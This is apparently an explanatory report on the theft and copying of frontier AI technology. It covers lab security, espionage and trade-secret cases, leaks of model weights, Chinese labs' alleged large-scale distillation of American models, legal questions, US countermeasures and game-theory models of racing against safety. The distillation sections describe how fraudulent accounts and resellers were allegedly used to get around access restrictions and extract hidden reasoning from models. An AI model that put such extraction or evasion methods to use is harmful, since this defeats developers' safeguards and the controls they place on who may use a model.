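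Rules alone would not get a lab to SL5, because it would also need knowledge and experience that it cannot buy. Intelligence agencies know which methods foreign hackers are using, but much of that information is classified. They also have long experience of defending against other states and catching spies. RAND concluded that labs would probably need help from the national security community to reach SL5. Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report, proposes a national sprint to get there.

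There are two good objections to relying on government help. First, the government is not always good at keeping secrets. RAND's examples of severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies, so government help would make theft harder but not impossible. Second, a lab that depends on officials for its security gives them influence over whom it hires and how it works. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is foreign, and warns that companies are much harder to protect in countries where the intelligence services operate against domestic targets. If the NSA designed a lab's defences, the lab would have little chance of keeping its weights from the US government. A lab might reasonably worry about that after the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic.

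The government could help labs a lot without close involvement. It could brief cleared employees on current threats, pay to develop secure hardware that every lab could buy, and have its own hackers test the defences of labs that ask for it. Vetting staff and supervising data centres would protect the weights better, but would also bring labs closer to soft nationalisation.

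## Espionage and trade-secret cases involving China

American officials regularly accuse China of stealing AI technology. The public evidence ranges from convictions, through criminal charges and official accusations, to press reports based on unnamed officials. It is often unclear who was behind a theft. A Chinese start-up that takes secrets from Google may harm Google as much as a spy would, but the theft does not show that the Chinese government steals AI.

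### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

The best-proven case of AI trade-secret theft is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to his personal cloud account. According to the indictment, he first pasted the material into the notes app on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

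The files ran to over 2,000 pages and described the supercomputers Google uses to train and run its large models. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine, and a network card that moves data between them. This know-how would be particularly useful in China, where companies have to link large numbers of weaker chips. The charges did not involve any model weights.

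Within weeks of the first uploads, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up. In 2023, he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentioned his experience with Google's computing platform: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company. Prosecutors said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern scanned his badge to make it seem he was at the office.

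Google discovered the main set of uploads only at the end of December 2023, about 19 months after they began. By then Ding had downloaded the files to his own computer and resigned, and Google had learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing.

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories and charged Ding twice for each, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and upheld the seven for trade-secret theft.

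Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and on 1 September sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Prosecutors had wanted 70 months and the probation office no more than six months, according to Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Ding must also pay Google about $190,000, as well as a fine. Mint gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500.

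### Why the espionage convictions failed

Economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that it will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The maximum sentence is 15 years per count, compared with 10 for ordinary trade-secret theft. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says prosecutors never proved that Ding was working for China, but the law does not require that. Chhabria ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported.

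The prosecution's difficulty was probably timing. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023. In late 2023, months after the last upload, he applied to a Shanghai talent programme, a government scheme that offers money and other support to people who bring expertise to China. He wrote that he would help the country reach "the international level" in computing power. The Justice Department said he also meant to help two state-controlled entities with a supercomputer and custom chips. But Chhabria asked what Ding knew or intended when he took the files, and found too little evidence that he had the Chinese government in mind then.

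Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The case proves a serious theft, but not that the Chinese state ordered it or received anything from it. The Justice Department is appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction.

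On 19 October, the State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's company, Zhisuan, as well as the start-up investor MiraclePlus and three firms linked to it. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the department said Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of trade secrets since 5 January 2023. The department accused MiraclePlus of giving Zhisuan seed money in return for shares. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested. Sanctions are an administrative measure, so the department did not have to convince a jury, and they add little to the evidence from the trial.

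Prosecutors have proved a state link in other industries, though they could not in Ding's case. The link was clear for Xu Yanjun because he was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security. He tried to obtain jet-engine technology from GE Aviation by inviting one of its engineers to China. Belgian police arrested him when he travelled to meet the engineer, and in 2022 an American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

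### Thefts from chipmakers

China's shortage of AI chips gives its companies a reason to steal manufacturing know-how too. Some of the strongest cases come from South Korea. In February 2025, a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking DRAM technology to ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading DRAM maker. DRAM is the standard type of computer memory, and manufacturers stack DRAM chips to make the high-bandwidth memory that China lacks.

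That December, prosecutors charged ten people over the leak of a newer generation of Samsung's DRAM technology to CXMT. Prosecutors alleged that one of the ten had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which no limit on outgoing network traffic would have stopped. Local government funds own part of CXMT, but prosecutors did not need to prove that the Chinese government was behind the leaks, because South Korean law punishes anyone who leaks key technology abroad, whoever receives it.

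The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Former employees of its American subsidiary took software code to XTAL, a Californian start-up. In 2019, a court ordered XTAL to pay ASML $845 million in a civil judgment, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. A Dutch newspaper linked the theft to the Chinese government, but Peter Wennink, ASML's chief executive at the time, denied that the company was the victim of a national conspiracy. In 2023, ASML said that a former employee in China had taken confidential data. The newspaper NRC later reported that he had gone to work for Huawei, but no court has established whether Huawei received the data.

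Some chip secrets are allegedly stolen to help companies outside China. In August 2025, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over secrets from TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. The prosecutors alleged that the secrets were meant to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier of chipmaking equipment.

The American case with the clearest connection to the Chinese state ended in an acquittal. In 2018, prosecutors charged Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned chipmaker, with conspiring to steal DRAM designs from the American company Micron. Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft and paid a $60 million fine. But in 2024, after a non-jury trial, a San Francisco judge found that prosecutors had not proved the charges against Jinhua.

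### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, on a charge of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The Justice Department said the device was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television, Asianet Newsable reported. The criminal complaint alleges that executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. No court had reached a verdict when the case became public.

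Jay Clayton, the head of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case in a television interview as an example of how far people will go to "supplant our leadership". He said both commercial and state-sponsored espionage were real, but he did not say a state was behind this case. No public evidence connects it to China.

### Hacking and other intelligence operations

Attribution is harder in hacking cases because most of the suspects never appear in court. In October 2024, OpenAI said that a suspected China-based group it called SweetSpecter had emailed its employees earlier that year, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. The attachment contained malware that could take screenshots and steal data, but OpenAI said its security systems had blocked the emails.

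The security company Proofpoint described a similar operation in May 2024. The attackers used the same family of malware on fewer than ten people, all of whom appeared to be connected to one leading American AI organisation. Proofpoint suggested that the attackers might be seeking unpublished information about generative AI, but did not firmly attribute the operation to the Chinese government.

Hackers also target people who advise on policy. In the summer of 2025, according to Proofpoint, a Chinese state-sponsored group posed as the chairman of the US House committee on competition with China in emails to specialists in US–China relations and trade at think tanks, universities and government agencies. Those specialists may well have known about plans for chip controls, but Proofpoint did not say that the group was specifically seeking information about AI policy.

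In September 2026, MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, alleged that a Chinese research institute was funding British academics' work on AI and passing the results to China's main spy agency. More than 100 academics may have helped without knowing it, according to Mint. Much academic research is published, so it is unclear how much secret knowledge China gained.

The most serious known break-in at an AI lab may not have involved China. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not tell the FBI.

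The White House's accusation in April 2026 that China was copying American models on an industrial scale was about distillation through proxy accounts.

### Jensen Huang's departure from Nvidia

On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told employees in a message that he had been unfaithful to his wife. India TV's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after two affair allegations* notes that he did not name the woman. Press reports had just linked him to Alice Huang (no relation), a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that buys Nvidia's chips.

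American intelligence officials reportedly circulated a memo in the spring alleging that a woman close to Jensen Huang was an asset of China's Ministry of State Security, according to IndustryWeek's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns*. They reportedly suspected that she was gathering information and trying to influence Huang's position on chip sales to China. Officials in Singapore suspect that Chinese intelligence recruited her after she had become close to him, which would mean the relationship did not begin as an intelligence operation. Huang has denied knowing of any ties she had to the Chinese government, according to a Guardian report relayed by Attack of the Fanboy's *Jensen Huang has resigned as the CEO of Nvidia* (2026).

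Nvidia's board said on 8 November that it had no reason to believe company secrets or national security had been compromised. It hired an outside law firm to lead an investigation, according to TheWrap's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Affair Scandal*. On 11 November, The New York Times reported that Huang had also had an affair with an Nvidia executive who worked under him. The company announced his resignation the next day without giving a reason. The second reported affair is another possible reason for his departure, so neither his resignation nor his reinstatement less than two weeks later shows whether the spying allegation is true.

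China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated". Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, told Mint in November that nobody had offered solid evidence either way. American authorities are separately investigating whether Megaspeed evaded export controls to send Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies, though evidence of chip smuggling would not prove spying.

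### Beijing's denials

The Chinese government has long denied accusations of espionage and says China is itself a victim of American spying. Its commerce ministry called the American sanctions over the Ding case "egregious" and promised "necessary measures" in response. It said China's progress in AI came from long-term basic research, investment and independent innovation, and had "nothing to do with" stolen trade secrets.

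The ministry could be right about Ding's files, because nobody has shown that a Chinese lab used them. But the denial goes too far as a statement about China's whole technology industry. The Seoul court's judgment on the Samsung leak is one counterexample.

The legal duty to support intelligence work also makes it hard to separate private theft from state theft in China. Lawyers for Liren Lai, who has pleaded guilty in an American case about recruiting US Navy staff as spies, wrote that a person in his position "is not free to tell the MSS [Ministry of State Security] no". They had an obvious reason to stress the pressure on him. China's intelligence services could probably demand stolen files from a start-up there, which is a good reason to worry about private theft but not evidence that this happened in any particular case.

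### Failed prosecutions under the China Initiative

American prosecutors have sometimes wrongly suspected people of espionage. In November 2018, the Justice Department started the China Initiative to find and punish economic spies. The programme increasingly pursued academics who had failed to report Chinese jobs or funding on grant forms. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had counted 77 cases, only about a quarter of which included charges of economic espionage or trade-secret theft. Of the 148 people charged, 130 were of Chinese heritage. Forty of the 148 had been convicted or pleaded guilty, although many cases were still open.

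Anming Hu, a nanotechnology professor at the University of Tennessee, was one of the first academics to go on trial. Prosecutors accused him of hiding his position at a Beijing university from NASA, which had funded his research. An FBI agent admitted in court to using false information against him. The jury could not agree, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him on all charges, according to LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021). By then he had spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job, though the university later took him back. In January 2022, prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a year after his arrest.

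The Justice Department ended the programme in February 2022. It said it had found no racial bias in its decisions, but accepted that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias. It promised to keep pursuing Chinese economic espionage in other ways. The Ding case fits that promise much better than the cases about grant forms.

The fear spread well beyond the people charged. The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities in 2021 and 2022, and 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers in the United States, while 61% said they had thought about leaving. Frightened people may have been more likely to answer, so the true shares could be lower.

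Driving such researchers away could help China more than many thefts would, because they take their judgement with them as well as their knowledge. The United States made this mistake in 1955, when it deported the rocket scientist Tsien Hsue-shen after holding him for five years on suspicion of communism. He went on to lead China's missile programme. AI labs depend heavily on Chinese-born researchers. The labs have good reason to watch for suspicious downloads by any employee, but suspecting people because of where they were born would miss thieves born elsewhere and push out loyal staff.

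### Whether a state has stolen a frontier model's weights

Nobody has publicly established that any state has stolen the weights of a frontier model. The International AI Safety Report reached this conclusion earlier, and the known cases of 2026 do not change it. Officials reportedly feared in June that a group linked to China had gained access to Claude Mythos, but even if it had, it could have used the model through an account without having the weights.

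Weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023, someone posted the weights of LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an overenthusiastic employee of a customer had leaked an older model. Neither leak is known to have involved a state operation, and neither model was the most capable of its time.

The court record is probably a poor guide to what intelligence services can do, because it covers only people who got caught. Ding, for example, was exposed partly because he advertised his knowledge of Google's technology to investors.

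## Copying models through their outputs

Distillation can be done without a break-in or a disloyal employee. The main American accusation against China's leading labs in 2026 was that they used distillation on a huge scale, without permission, to copy the abilities of American models.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). (Helen Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board.) In the original version, the student copies the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. If the teacher assigns a photo a 90% chance of showing a dog, 9% a wolf and 1% a cat, the student learns to produce the same numbers.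 This way, it also learns that dogs look more like wolves than like cats.

A chatbot's customers normally see only text, so a company that distils a competitor's model has to use a cruder method:

1. It writes thousands of questions in an area where its own model is weak, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It throws out the bad answers. It can run computer code to see if it works, and have a model score the rest.
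4. It trains the student on the remaining pairs of questions and answers.

In the last step, training adjusts the student's weights to make each token (a word or part of a word) of the teacher's stored answers more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. It does this by minimising the sum of −log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the question, yₜ is the teacher's token at position t and p is the probability the student gives it.

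The dataset used to copy a model can be small. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Reuters reported the case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

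The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student attempts a problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that the teacher grades highly. The student then learns from its own work instead of only imitating the teacher's.

### What the student learns

Distillation works best for a narrow skill that is visible in the teacher model's output. Cheung reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that researchers from a Chinese military unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train small models to summarise computer code, and found no significant difference in quality between the small models' summaries and GPT-3.5's. The ability to solve harder problems is more difficult to copy from answers alone, because the answer to a mathematical problem, for example, may not show how the teacher found it. The teacher's step-by-step reasoning is therefore the most valuable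 material for distillation, and American labs now hide most of it.

A student model learns little about subjects nobody asked the teacher model about. It also needs considerable ability beforehand, which it gets from pretraining, the first stage of training. Toner writes that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of training but not "steal" a whole model, so a distiller still has to pay for chips and engineers. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

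The teacher's safeguards probably do not transfer well to the student. Some are filters and account checks that run outside the model, so they stay at the lab. The student could in principle learn to refuse dangerous requests by imitating the teacher's refusals, but a company collecting programming answers has no reason to keep those refusals. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* adds that a student trained only on harmless help with code may still learn skills useful for cyberattacks.

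OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial interest in describing their competitors' models as unsafe. A distiller can add its own safeguards, but it will choose the ones it needs. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

### The accusations in order

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service for developers, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek's employees had written code to get around OpenAI's restrictions and collect its models' answers.

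Anthropic published the first large figures on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accusing three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the labs allegedly went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced those Anthropic closed. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

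On 23 April, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memorandum to federal agencies that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) reports that the State Department then told its diplomats to raise the matter with their host countries and sent Beijing a formal protest. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations "pure slander".

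In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about an even bigger campaign. It said people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used almost 25,000 accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). That is about 640,000 a day. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, three senior officials claimed publicly that the company had trained it on answers from Claude Fable 5. One of them, Jacob Helberg, by then an under secretary of state, called it a "heist".

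In a joint advisory on 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said this had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

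More accusations followed that autumn. OpenAI reported a campaign in July, centred on people associated with Moonshot, to extract hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models. It counted 16,000 such requests from over 4,000 users, but said the attempts were "not necessarily successful", according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In October, The Information reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra for their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that this claim rests on unnamed sources and that nobody has published technical records to support it.

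### How good the evidence is

Some Chinese developers have said in print that they trained models on the outputs of American models. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers don't show how much of this the companies do for their flagship models, or whether they use false accounts.

Outsiders have to rely mostly on the accusers for that. Anthropic published totals and said it identified the labs from internet addresses, data attached to the requests, and in some cases information from other companies that had seen the same users. It said some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This would be strong evidence if outsiders could check it, but Anthropic did not publish the records. Its totals may also be imprecise, since the resellers mixed the labs' requests with those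 of unrelated customers.

Much of the September advisory closely matches what Anthropic had already published, including MiniMax's switch within 24 hours, so it is less independent than it looks. The agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction, and SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the Chinese government's awareness as an inference. Reuters found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not tell companies to distil American models. According to one of Reuters' sources, Chinese developers have asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends, which they would be unlikely to do if the state were running the campaigns. On the public evidence, companies are doing the copying, and Beijing probably knows about it and tolerates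 it.

According to SecureWorld, the agencies wrote that DeepSeek's campaign helped train its V3 and R1 models, and listed GPT-5 among its targets. But R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so the original R1 cannot have learned from GPT-5. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models.

The claim about Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 is possible, but the dates leave little time for it. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June before the Commerce Department's order took it offline, and again from 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the middle of July, so it had less than three weeks of access, nearly all of it just before the release. It could have used Fable 5's answers only in the last stages of training. According to Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested Kimi K3 and concluded that Moonshot had trained it on data from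 an older Claude model but not from Fable 5. His conclusion supports the general accusation against Moonshot but counts against the version officials publicised.

Users also posted screenshots of Kimi K3 identifying itself as Claude. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences had earlier got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to identify itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its maker. This is weak evidence of a deliberate campaign, because a model can pick up such phrases from the many chatbot conversations on ordinary web pages. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent claimed in July that the government had found American watermarks, or hidden statistical marks, in many Chinese models. This finding would be much stronger evidence if the government published it.

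Moonshot denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design. None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development. A US official told Reuters that in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

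### How much distillation adds

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed and listed engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. Toner also doubts that distillation is the main factor, and says the public evidence does not show how much it contributes. Cheung, a strong critic of the practice, calls it essential to the rise of Chinese AI in one place and "not decisive" in another.

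Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation helps Chinese labs, but the size of their lag gives a rough upper limit. Based on computing power alone, they should be about 13 months behind, but they are actually six to eight months behind. Distillation, efficient engineering and everything else that helps them therefore make up about five to seven months. Distillation might account for two or three of those months, or for most of them.

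A few billion tokens are far less than 1% of the trillions of words that go into a frontier model. But they are worked solutions to hard problems, used in the later stages of training, where a small amount of good data can have a large effect. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that Moonshot would still have had to do a lot of its own work to build a model as good as Kimi K3.

American countermeasures have started to provide a better test. Anthropic said on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the amount of data distillers took from Claude by about 90% to 99% (The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). Six weeks later, Z.AI was behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown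 threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

That suggests distillation matters to Z.AI, although the source is anonymous and the company still released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month. If the safeguards hold and Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, there will be a stronger case that distillation contributed a lot to their progress. But new American limits on computing power took effect in November, so it will be hard to separate their effect from that of the safeguards.

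### Whether "theft" is the right word

Copying a model through its outputs is most clearly a breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require customers to get permission to do so. A lab could sue for damages, but it would have to collect them from a company in China.

Trade-secret law is harder to apply. American law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Answers that a lab sells to any paying customer are hardly secret, and the law allows reverse engineering, which means working out how a product was made by studying it. Reasoning that a lab deliberately hides is much more likely to be protected, especially if someone lied to get it, because misrepresentation is one of the "improper means" the law forbids.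 Toner suggests that the law might also cover recreating a competitor's training data through distillation. No American court is known to have ruled on any of these questions.

According to Just Security, the federal computer fraud law may fit more directly, since the labs doing the copying allegedly used false accounts to get around access restrictions. But the Supreme Court read that law narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), partly because a broad reading could make ordinary people criminals for breaking a website's terms. Copyright also offers little help to the labs whose models were copied. It protects the wording of an answer but not the model's skill in producing it, and American law gives no copyright to text without a human author.

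Han Shuo, a Chinese legal scholar whom Cheung cites, regards the labs' bans on distillation as practically unenforceable. He proposes that Beijing let Chinese companies distil foreign models even if the owners object, as long as the companies pay the owners a set fee.

American labs also rely on distillation. Google, for instance, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models in their research, and the labs mostly accept this as long as the result does not compete with their products.

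A bigger embarrassment for the labs is that they trained their own models on other people's books, articles and pictures, usually without asking. It is difficult for them to defend that as fair while calling it theft to train on a chatbot's answers. Many of the people who made those works have sued. In 2025, an American judge ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train on books it had bought but not build a library of pirated copies, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

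The ruling on Anthropic's books depended on how the company got them, which also suggests a reasonable way to judge distillation. A Chinese lab that pays for answers and breaks a clause in the contract does something much less serious than one that creates thousands of false identities to reach a service closed to it. Both are "unauthorised copying". Calling it "theft" is defensible when a lab obtains hidden reasoning by deception, but politicians use the word for all of these cases.

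### Military use

In July, Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reviewed more than 80 papers and patent applications by Chinese researchers. SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026) reports their finding that several institutions linked to the military had used the output of American models to train their own systems.

Most of the examples in Cheung's account for Jamestown are modest. Researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police used answers from an early OpenAI system to improve a model. Others, at a university that grew out of the weapons industry, distilled Claude into a tool for sorting text and proposed using it to monitor social media. Cheung also describes military researchers studying how to remove watermarks that would reveal a student model's origin. He notes that Chinese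 journals take a year or two to publish such work, so the papers mostly concern models from 2023 and 2024, and newer projects are probably more capable.

These papers are better evidence of military interest than of deployed weapons. The Chinese army may benefit more from distillation indirectly, since it can use any open-weight model that Moonshot or DeepSeek has improved with answers from Claude. American officials have used this argument to treat distillation as a security problem, but it holds only to the extent that distillation improves those models.

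### What Washington has done about it

The April memorandum promised to share information with the labs, help them coordinate, develop best practices and "explore a range of measures" to punish those responsible. Uren thought these steps would not stop Chinese labs, and compared them to 20 years of ineffective American responses to Chinese intellectual-property theft.

In the September advisory, the agencies went further and advised labs to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, since a distiller who knew would find another way in. This could work well against a company that trains on everything it collects. But The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distillation would also get worse answers and never find out. Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its own safeguards below 0.1%, but even that rate could affect many customers of a company with millions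 of users.

RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical defences alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil. Distillers reportedly switched from Claude to GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defences. If true, this shows that stronger defences at one lab can push distillers to another.

Existing export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Just Security proposes that the Commerce Department start by putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on its Entity List, so that suppliers would need a licence to sell them American technology. If the distillation continued, the president would declare a national emergency, cut the companies off from American cloud services and impose sanctions on the people involved. The last step would be to freeze the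 companies' assets and bar Americans from dealing with them. China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, for which the United States has few substitutes.

The Entity List alone would probably achieve little. Zhipu has been on it since January 2025 for its alleged role in military modernisation, yet the September advisory accuses it of extracting billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. Chinese companies have also set up new subsidiaries within weeks of being listed.

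Washington has also held back for diplomatic reasons. Collins (2026) reported in June, in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, that the administration nearly put DeepSeek on the list over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but that the White House decided against it to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about the subject in mid-November, the department pointed to earlier statements, including Bessent's.

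Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, urged Congress in May 2025 to criminalise intentional distillation that breaches a company's terms. Such a law would remove some of the legal doubt, but American prosecutors would still struggle to reach defendants in China, and the law could also apply to academics unless Congress exempted them. As late as November 2026, Reuters wrote that distillation "is not illegal". Toner advised senators to prefer measures that also help against hacking and disloyal staff, such as sharing intelligence about threats, because a narrow campaign against distillation could draw attention away from more damaging kinds of theft.

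The measure most likely to hurt Chinese labs restricts their access to chips abroad. Since 19 November, certain overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation would affect some Chinese labs sooner, by disrupting updates between major releases, while the limits on computing power would have a major impact on pretraining flagship models. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations said that if the company lost all access to computing power abroad, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year.

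## How theft and state control change the incentive to invest in safety

Hacking, disloyal staff and distillation can shorten a leading lab's lead. A government that merges or takes over labs removes some of the leader's rivals. Either change can affect how much a lab invests in safety, because testing and delay use up part of its lead. Several researchers have studied this with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Their models can show the direction of an effect and what it depends on, but the researchers assumed the models' numbers rather than measuring them.

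### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

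A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival's victory. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. The lead is on the same scale as safety, so a leader with D = 0.3 can take 0.3 more precautions than its rival before the rival draws level. The leader's best choice follows from the rival's options:

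1. The leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the rival has to cut its own safety to just below s − D.
2. If the rival overtakes, its AI works with a probability of about s − D, so that is also its expected payoff.
3. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the rival then gets 1 − e. Its expected payoff is s(1 − e).
4. The rival stays behind as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

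The leader can therefore choose safety of at most D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1, without letting the rival overtake. If it chose less than this maximum, it would still win but would run a greater risk of disaster for no benefit.

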